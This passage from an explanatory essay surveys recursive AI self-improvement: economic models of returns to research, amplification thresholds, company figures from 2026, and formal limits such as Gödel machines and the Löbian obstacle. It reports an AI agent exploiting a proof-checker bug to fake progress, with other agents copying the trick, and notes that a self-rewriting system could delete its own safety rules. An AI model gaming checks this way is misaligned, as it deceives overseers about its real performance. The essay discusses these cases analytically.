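Economists measure progress against research effort instead of time, which also means they don't need a scale of intelligence. They ask how much AI software improves when the total amount of research done on it doubles. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data and methods, and its quality might be measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability.

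Once AI does all the research, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, or better ones. In the simplest version of the model,

$$A = X^r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = A,$$

where $X$ is all the research effort so far, $A$ is the quality of the software, and $r$ is the return to research. The second equation feeds the software's quality back in as new effort.

Going from 1,000 units of effort to 2,000 takes twice as much extra work as going from 500 to 1,000. But the software is now $2^r$ times as good, so the work goes $2^r$ times as fast. Each doubling of effort therefore takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the last. That is 0.87 times as long if $r$ is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if $r$ is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year:

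| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With $r$ at 0.8, progress slows but never stops. With $r$ at 1.2, the model gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems, frictions usually slow it long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

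Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. The most detailed study, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024. For computer chess, where they had the best data, they found 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a likely range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Their middle estimates for computer vision and several other fields were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of about 1.25, taken from the same research.

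Chan and colleagues rely mainly on 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of returns in three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Using averages of the central values, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements alone currently halve the computing power needed for training about every four and a half months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. At the bottom of two of the three ranges, progress in the model slows down instead.

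The true value of $r$ could be higher or lower than these estimates. They come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only at large scale. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill also counted researchers by the names on published papers, a rough measure when companies keep much of their work secret.

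### The recursive reproduction number

The simple returns model assumes that AI does all the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a model that also covers research by people and AI together. It has a "recursive reproduction number", which works much like the reproduction number of a disease. An outbreak grows when each case causes more than one new case, and gains in AI amplify when each gain leads to a larger one. The number is

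$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$ is the recursive gain, the proportional rise in research productivity for each unit of AI capability, if nothing prevents researchers from using it fully.
- $\chi$ (chi) is the operational closure, the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and ends up in the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $\sigma$ (sigma) is the hardness of the frontier, the proportional fall in research productivity for each unit of capability because the remaining problems are harder.

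Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose $a$ is 5, $\chi$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 2. If a laboratory gets ahead by 0.01 units, its next improvements are 2 per cent harder to find, but its researchers are $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ per cent more productive. $R$ is therefore $4/2 = 2$, and the laboratory speeds up and its lead grows. If the laboratory can test only a few of the ideas that its AI produces, and $\chi$ falls to 0.3, productivity rises by only 1.5 per cent. $R$ is then $1.5/2 = 0.75$, and the lead shrinks.

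Closure $\chi$ can be high with people still involved, provided they quickly check and adopt their AI's ideas. It can also be low in a fully autonomous system if most of the system's results fail when tested.

In Burtsev's model, amplification begins when $R$ passes 1, whatever the system's level of intelligence. Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin with a machine that surpassed every human, but in this model a system well below that level could already be amplifying its gains, and a superintelligence working on very hard problems might not be.

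The speed of progress also doesn't show whether $R$ is above or below 1. A laboratory that doubles its budget advances faster, but in the basic model it also reaches the harder problems sooner, so $R$ stays the same. An $R$ slightly above 1 has almost no visible effect at first, because each gain takes time to produce a better research system and a lead can grow by at most a factor of $R$ per development cycle. With an $R$ of 1.05 and a six-month cycle, a lead would take at least seven years to double. Even with an $R$ of 2, it could at most double every six months, however many researchers the laboratory had.

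### When amplification runs out

Burtsev also works out what happens if a given approach to AI has a limit. He places today's capability at 0 and the limit at 1, and lets the frontier harden as

$$\sigma = \frac{2}{1-x}$$

where $x$ is the current capability. For illustration, he marks AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. These marks, like the limit itself, are assumptions about one approach, and a new type of AI could move the limit outwards.

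Suppose the realised gain, $g = \chi a$, stays constant. Then $R = g(1-x)/2$, which falls to 1 at $x = 1 - 2/g$. A gain of 4 ends amplification at the AGI mark and a gain of 10 ends it at the ASI mark. If gains feed back without delay, the speed of progress is proportional to $(1-x)^2 e^{gx}$. The table gives speeds as multiples of the starting speed:

| Capability | σ | R if g = 4 | Speed if g = 4 | R if g = 10 | Speed if g = 10 |
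|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 37 |
| 0.8 (ASI) | 10 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1 | 119 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 81 |

Progress is fastest where $R$ equals 1, and it continues afterwards. With a gain of 4, amplification ends at the AGI mark, but the system is still improving at about its original speed when it reaches the ASI mark.

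In Burtsev's own scenarios, $\chi$ rises from a half towards 1 as AI improves, with a delay of six months. He set the baseline so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years, roughly in line with surveys of experts. The ranges where $R$ exceeds 1 follow from his formulas.

| Recursive gain a | Where R is above 1 | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
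| 0 | Nowhere | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | Nowhere | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years even in the scenario where $R$ never reaches 1. With a gain of 3, $R$ peaks at about 1.06 and amplification ends well before AGI, but feedback still brings ASI forward by 71 years. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$.

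### Several laboratories together

Laboratories also learn from one another by reading papers, hiring one another's staff and using one another's models. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above 1 together even when each one alone is below 1.

Suppose two laboratories face equally hard problems. In each cycle, a gain in either one produces 0.6 times as much further gain in the same laboratory and 0.5 times as much in the other. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone. But together, if the first laboratory gains 1 unit, the next cycle brings 0.6 units there and 0.5 at the other, a total of 1.1. The cycle after that brings 1.21, and the gains keep growing. With more laboratories and unequal transfers, the long-run growth factor per cycle is the largest eigenvalue of a table that lists how much each laboratory's gains add to its own and every other's.

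In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three open laboratories, each with feedback below 1, go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they put in 25 per cent more effort and one of them starts with feedback of exactly 1. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore correctly report that its research was not amplifying itself, even while the industry's research as a whole was.

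### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires acceleration that lasts until machines are far beyond people, not just a short burst. He thinks this strong claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, for example, covers only a small step near the human level.

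One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Defenders of the explosion reply that automation would supply the researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of research takes a model about 500,000 of them. Dividing one by the other gives

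$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 20 \text{ million researchers.}$$

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and today's models aren't yet as good as expert researchers. A gain of 20 million researchers would also happen only once. After that, the workforce has to keep growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which is what an $r$ above 1 means. The estimates of $r$ already account for that difficulty, so this objection holds only if they are too high.

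Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. A program that adds 200 Elo points a year improves linearly, while METR's time horizons, which measure much the same kind of progress in hours, have grown exponentially. Neither scale measures how much useful research the better system does, which is what matters for self-improvement.

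Thorstad is clearly right that physical limits must eventually end the acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that $r$ must drop below 1 at some point, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Thorstad's demand for evidence is therefore stronger against claims of indefinite growth than against claims of a temporary burst, which might still last long enough for AI to cross several of the thresholds for superintelligence.

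### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns bottlenecks, and the most disputed one is computing power. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

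Whether AI research accelerates itself depends mainly on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments. If its output is the square root of the product of the two, output rises tenfold. If its output is their harmonic mean, with each starting at 1, output less than doubles, and even a million times as many researchers would not quite double it.

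Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by studying how companies responded to changes in the prices of researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

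Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, but they make training cheaper too. If an improvement halves the cost of training, a company can train a model twice as large for the same money, and an experiment that has to keep pace with that model costs as much as before. A better reply is that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in large models, and might learn to predict it more accurately. It is unclear how accurate these predictions can become. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If so, some of the most valuable ideas may be hard to spot in small experiments.

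A large training run can last three months or more, and extra researchers can't shorten it much. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its main training instead of training a new one.

AI may also help with some parts of the work much more than others, which would cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to $50.5 million. Progress looks dramatic at first, but the total will stay above $50 million unless AI also improves the other process.

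AI research done by AI might accelerate itself without making AI much better at anything else. It requires only skill at improving algorithms, which is relatively easy to train because a computer can score the results. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could therefore become far better than people at AI research and still not meet any definition of superintelligence that requires it to excel at nearly everything.

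Better AI could ease the limit on computing power by earning more revenue to spend on chips, but data centres take years to build. In one of Burtsev's examples, an ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as an AGI. When AGI arrives, the available computing power is twice what an AGI needs, and it grows by about 28 per cent a year. At that rate, there is enough to run an ASI after 15.6 years, about four years after the software is ready.

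### What companies measured in 2026

Most of the figures companies published in 2026 measure how much they use AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

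Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, found experts divided over what such use means. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was on its way, and others as an ordinary extension of earlier software tools. The figures fit both views, because a researcher can use AI all day without the research going much faster. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take 40 per cent of their time and now goes eight times as fast, while the rest of the work is unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of

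$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/8} = 1.54.$$

Even that assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

Figures on autonomy are more relevant to this question. In August, Anthropic's AI systems completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. At Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3 per cent of code changes by September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 per cent of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct mistakes or rewrite important parts.

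Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. This is some of the most direct evidence available, because it concerns the models and not just the code. It isn't decisive, because equal gains on the index may not mean equal gains in ability.

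In November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI was helping to design the models, generate their training data and find their bugs. He did not say that the process runs on its own.

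The two statements could both be true. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives to AI research, and others only for full autonomy or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Google DeepMind has recursive self-improvement by the loosest definition, and AI's contribution to its research could be large even with $R$ well below 1. The company's four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Still, the October report had credited Argon's success to computing power and investment, so the company's account of its progress seems to have changed.

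Estimates of the speed-up at other companies vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at around 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. Such reports depend on how well people can judge how long their work would have taken without AI. METR's estimates for Anthropic, which rely on benchmarks, are almost as uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already accelerating the company's work, but that a system able to design its own successor without people has not arrived and is not inevitable.

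Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether a speed-up of this size is enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

1. The return to research. They take this to be about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled.
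2. The rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of points that more efficient algorithms add to the index. They use an estimate of about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, or about 7 points for a threefold gain.

The middle quantity must therefore be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent per point. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of about 0.6.

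If the return to research is 1, then once algorithms have become three times as efficient, research effort must triple for the next threefold gain to come as quickly. The improved AI scores 7 points higher on the index. At a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point, it makes research only about 1.9 times as productive, so more people and chips have to supply the rest of the increase. At 15 per cent per point, the AI would come close to supplying all of it.

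By this estimate, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. But the calculation is rough, and if the return to research were 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think this figure has been rising. Two of the same researchers write in the METR note that acceleration might fizzle out for many reasons, but that the evidence for each is not overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

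The companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing how much they spend on running AI systems for research, as opposed to experiments and salaries. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this for any of them. The share spent on running AI systems may be changing fast, since OpenAI reported in July that the portion of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate how fast research effort is growing, which is needed to estimate the return to research.

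## Can a system improve itself past the limits of its own design?

Even a strong feedback loop stalls if the system's design limits what it can become. Suppose a program's job is to put a million names in alphabetical order, and it works by comparing two names at a time. It could improve in three ways:

- **Tuning a fixed design.** The program could change which names it compares first. Mathematicians have proved that any method based on comparing pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons on average. Merge sort, a method from 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so there is little left to gain.
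- **Rewriting the design.** The program could rewrite itself to drop names into trays by letter. It would then never compare two names, so the old limit would no longer apply.
- **Building a different successor.** The program could write a new program for a thousand processors and hand over the job.

Something still has to read all the names under any design, so some limits come from the task and others from the design. Most known results about self-improvement constrain only one or two of these three cases.

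### Limits on every design

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed self-improving programs and the limits on computation that restrict them. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) summarise Yampolskiy's three levels. At the lowest level, a program changes its code without getting better, like a computer virus that rewrites itself. In weak self-improvement, it gets better within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, it also gets better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

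Some limits hold at every level of intelligence. No program can turn itself into one that solves an uncomputable problem, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program improves what it computes. An examiner can test a new version for an hour and count its mistakes, but the program might still fail in the second hour. Schmidhuber, whose self-rewriting machine is discussed below, considers the theorem irrelevant to most real machines because they face a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

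Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite a 2010 argument by Mahoney that growth through self-improvement is at most logarithmic. The argument applies to a program that receives no input and makes no random choices. The original program and the number one billion, which takes only about 30 extra bits, are enough to describe the program's billionth successor, so in this sense the successor contains almost nothing new.

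A short description can produce great ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at the game by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search, but that it could play extremely well without searching them all.

### Training on its own output

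A language model can generate text and then train on it. This is tuning, because it changes the numbers inside the model but not the design. In 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil offered a proof that such training can't improve a model without limit unless there is a signal from outside. The proof assumes that the share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero, and that each generation learns by imitating a finite sample of the previous one's output.

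The following example shows why imitation alone fails. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's solutions use an unusually good method, and the next model trains on 100 of those solutions. The chance that none of the 100 uses the good method is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The good method's share may rise or fall by luck, but on average it stays at 1 per cent. If it falls to zero, the method is gone, since nothing outside the loop can bring it back. Over many generations, the good method has a 1 per cent chance of taking over and a 99 per cent chance of disappearing. A bad method that started with the same share would have the same chances.

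If a checking program rejects every wrong solution before the next round of training, right answers become more common. The program supplies information that the model didn't have, so the proof no longer applies. AlphaZero had this kind of check because the rules of chess determine who won.

Experiments on language models are consistent with this. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively training models on their own output makes their performance plateau or even decline, but they also cite several methods that succeed by selecting or improving the data first. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where formal checkers judge the results and weakest where models judge themselves. In one study they describe, models that revised their own literary translations improved fluency and style much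 more than accuracy.

Zenil's result rules out endless improvement by imitation alone, but it doesn't apply to a model that learns from experiments, users or a reliable checker.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works like this:

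1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment, and a formula for utility, such as the total reward it expects over the rest of its life.
2. The proof searcher tries out programs that generate possible rewrites and proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that
$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}),$$
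where $u$ is the expected utility.
4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

In the third step, the option to keep searching includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that it should leave for the shop now, without first working out the best route.

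Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite "globally optimal", but this is relative to the machine's axioms and original way of searching, so the result may not be the best possible machine.

Gödel's theorem limits the machine because there are true statements that its axioms can't prove. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's speed, but only if one of these statements is true. The rewrite would work, but the machine would have to reject it because it couldn't prove that. Schmidhuber lets the machine add observations to its proofs, which helps with facts about the world, but it can't derive mathematical axioms stronger than the ones it started with.

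The theorem doesn't establish how many improvements the machine would miss, and the number could be small. The time needed to find a proof is probably a bigger problem. A proof has to cover how the new code will behave in an uncertain world, and even a simple change to a modern AI system is hard to analyse in this way. A Gödel machine with a hard enough task might spend its whole run searching for a proof and never change its code.

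### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another problem with proof in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, $T$. The agent can't check every future action in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

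Löb's theorem makes this guarantee impossible to obtain within $T$. If $\Box S$ stands for "$T$ proves $S$", the theorem is

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S.$$

Let $S$ be "pressing the red button is safe". The general guarantee would include the statement "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true". But if $T$ proved this conditional statement, it would also prove that pressing the button is safe, whatever the button does. The same would hold for every other action, so a proof of safety would be worthless.

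The Löbian obstacle is that an agent can't prove in general that a successor with an equally strong proof system is safe, even if it is. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but if every generation did the same, each would be able to prove less than the last.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the obstacle also affects a machine that rewrites itself, because the machine can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound. A Gödel machine may face this difficulty when the value of a rewrite depends on which further rewrites its new version will approve.

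There are several partial solutions:

- Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which an endless series of agents can each justify the next, without any of them falling below a set level of proving power.
- *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes a successor that may think but not act, so that the original agent keeps control of what happens.
- Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced certainty with probabilities, which avoids part of the problem.
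- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle by giving up some of the standard assumptions behind Löb's theorem.

None of these fully covers the case that matters most for superintelligence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this harder case, in which an agent has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy. People who build advanced AI have the same problem, and they may not fully understand their own goals either.

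The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successors, so it doesn't stop a reckless agent or one that is willing to rely on evidence. Mathematicians trust arithmetic although they can't prove it consistent without assuming something at least as open to doubt.

### Does self-improvement require self-knowledge?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if its ability to examine itself reaches a level they call the "introspection threshold".

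In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. His solution was a machine with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The controller directs the copier to duplicate the blueprint and the constructor to build a new machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine. A change to the blueprint can give the machine's descendants new abilities.

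A program can contain a description of itself in much the same way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program with source code $\omega$ such that

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}.$$

Here $f_T$ simulates the program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates what happened, and $M$ writes a modified program. The symbol $\varphi$ stands for what a program computes, and $\simeq$ means that two programs give the same results.

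Taken literally, this equation is a problem for their argument, because it means the modified program behaves exactly like the original. A closely related form of Kleene's theorem repairs the argument. For any computable way of editing code, there is a program that outputs an edited version of its own code, and the edited version can behave differently.

The formal condition for crossing the threshold is that the system has a working body, a description of that whole body, and an interpreter that can read the description and rebuild the body from it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a finite system needs this structure if it can deliberately rewrite any part of itself and keep that ability afterwards, without anyone supplying its source code.

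Their theorem doesn't establish a threshold for improvement, for several reasons:

- **The condition isn't sufficient.** They prove that a program with this structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. But the proof lets it step through every possible text and accept every change. Finding a particular improvement 1,000 bits long could take more than $10^{300}$ steps. They acknowledge that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance.
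- **The condition isn't necessary for getting better.** A program could improve a great deal while one part of its code stayed fixed.
- **Outside help is easy to provide.** A program that opens its own source file gets its code from the computer's operating system, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would say that it isn't fully autonomous, but it could still improve.
- **A different successor doesn't require self-knowledge.** People design AI systems without having a complete description of the human brain.

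The paper reviews other researchers' tests of self-knowledge in language models and reports no new experiments. The results are mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had been trained on records of that behaviour. Another study tested 21 models and found no such advantage when they predicted their own judgements about language. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have partial and unreliable self-knowledge, which seems fair. They leave open whether better self-knowledge would bring a sudden or a gradual change, so the "threshold" is a hypothesis about real AI systems, not a finding.

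One result matters for safety. If a system can rewrite all its code, it can also rewrite any safety rule in that code, so a rule that it can't remove has to be enforced from outside the system.

### Testing instead of proving

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. They point out that proof is impractical even for simple changes. For example, an extra tool could confuse a coding agent's model, even if the tool seems certain to help.

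Their system started with one simple agent, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it did the following:

1. It picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studied records of its own test results and suggested a new feature for itself.
3. The agent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
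4. The new agent took a coding test. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if its score was lower than its parent's.

The table lists the scores of the original agent and the best one found. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
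| Polyglot (full test) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, for the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the agents had learned more than how to pass one test with one model. The improvements were ordinary. The agents learned to view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best attempt.

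Liu and colleagues distinguish four things that can change in a self-improving agent, which helps to show how far this experiment went:

| Part | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| The model | Fixed |
| The harness, meaning the tools and instructions around the model | Changed |
| The environment, including the tasks | Fixed |
| The improver, which proposes and selects changes | Partly changed: new agents did the editing, but the rules for choosing and keeping agents stayed the same |

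The system rewrote part of its design, but it couldn't retrain the model it used for reasoning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining for future work because of the cost.

In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and a bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoided this problem, and the line leading to the best agent included two temporary drops in score. The full system was still improving during its 80 rounds, and nobody knows where it would have stopped. One run took about two weeks.

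The experiment assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that this isn't always true. Their system judges an agent by its descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Suppose one agent scores 50 per cent and its best descendant scores 52, while another scores 40 per cent and has a descendant that scores 60. The second agent would be the better ancestor, but a search based on current scores would favour the first.

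The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another system from 2026, changes the evaluators as well as the agents. The evaluators change in stages, so the standard stays stable long enough for agents to improve against it. Changing the evaluators removes one of the fixed parts but makes progress harder to judge, since a higher score may come from an easier evaluator.

Even a fixed test can reward the wrong change. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried to warn the organisers. A system that improved itself by using that checker to select agents would have become better at cheating.

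### Design, data and cooperation

The self-modifying agents mostly improved their own code. Genewein and colleagues describe two other routes to recursive improvement and compare all three with human evolution:

- **Design** is like genetic evolution. AI produces better code, training methods or chips for the next system. Human genes change slowly, but AI systems can edit their designs quickly.
- **Data** is like culture. AI produces proofs, tools and notes that save later systems from repeating the work. AlphaZero improved by this route while its design stayed fixed.
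- **Cooperation** is like the division of labour. Specialists work more efficiently, which frees resources for more specialists. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming.

A group of cooperating AI systems could overcome a limit on individual systems, because the group can improve while each member stays the same. Cooperation may not contribute much yet, since most AI "specialists" are copies of one general model with different instructions. Their gains often come from working in parallel.

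The data route may have a limit that Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed that AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. He argues that computation can't discover such concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model could work out general relativity if it were trained on an enormous amount of text containing only the science known before Newton.

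That is probably true, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics to do it. A fairer test would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on one another's results until they had done a comparable amount of work.

AI proofs of open problems, such as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, show that models can go beyond what people already know. But a proof might only combine known ideas in a new way, so these results don't settle whether models can form new concepts. Lerchner's claim about experience is also open to doubt, since a robot might test its ideas against the world without feeling anything. If the barrier is real, AI might have to learn from raw observations and experiments, and it would then improve only as fast as it could run those experiments. Even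 so, large groups of human-level systems might become superintelligent together.

### What the limits leave possible

| Limit | Cases it constrains | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum work for a task | All three | Doing the task with less work than any method needs | Approximate answers, or faster hardware |
| Rice's theorem | All three | A general test of whether any change helps | Testing particular changes for a limited time |
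| Zenil's result | Tuning | Unlimited improvement by imitating its own output | Learning from checkers, people or experiments |
| Gödel's theorem | Rewriting, if it requires proof | Proving the value of every useful rewrite | Making the rewrites it can prove, or testing the rest |
| Löbian obstacle | Rewriting or building a successor, if it requires proof | A general proof that an equally strong successor is sound | Partial guarantees, or trust based on evidence |
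| Introspection theorem | Rewriting | Complete self-rewriting with neither a self-description nor outside help | Partial rewriting, outside help or a different successor |

The abstraction barrier isn't in the table because nobody has proved that it exists.

None of these limits refers to the human level, and several apply to people too. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound, and they have no general test for good ideas, yet they have built machines that outperform them at many tasks. The limits therefore give no reason to expect self-improvement to stop just below superintelligence, or at any other particular level. They also don't support the sharp barriers that Lem and Orion's Arm placed between kinds of mind.

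A system is unlikely to become superintelligent by thinking in isolation and proving each step safe. A system that tests its changes in the real world has a much better chance, but it can only select for what its tests measure.

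## How do the fictional and academic scales compare?

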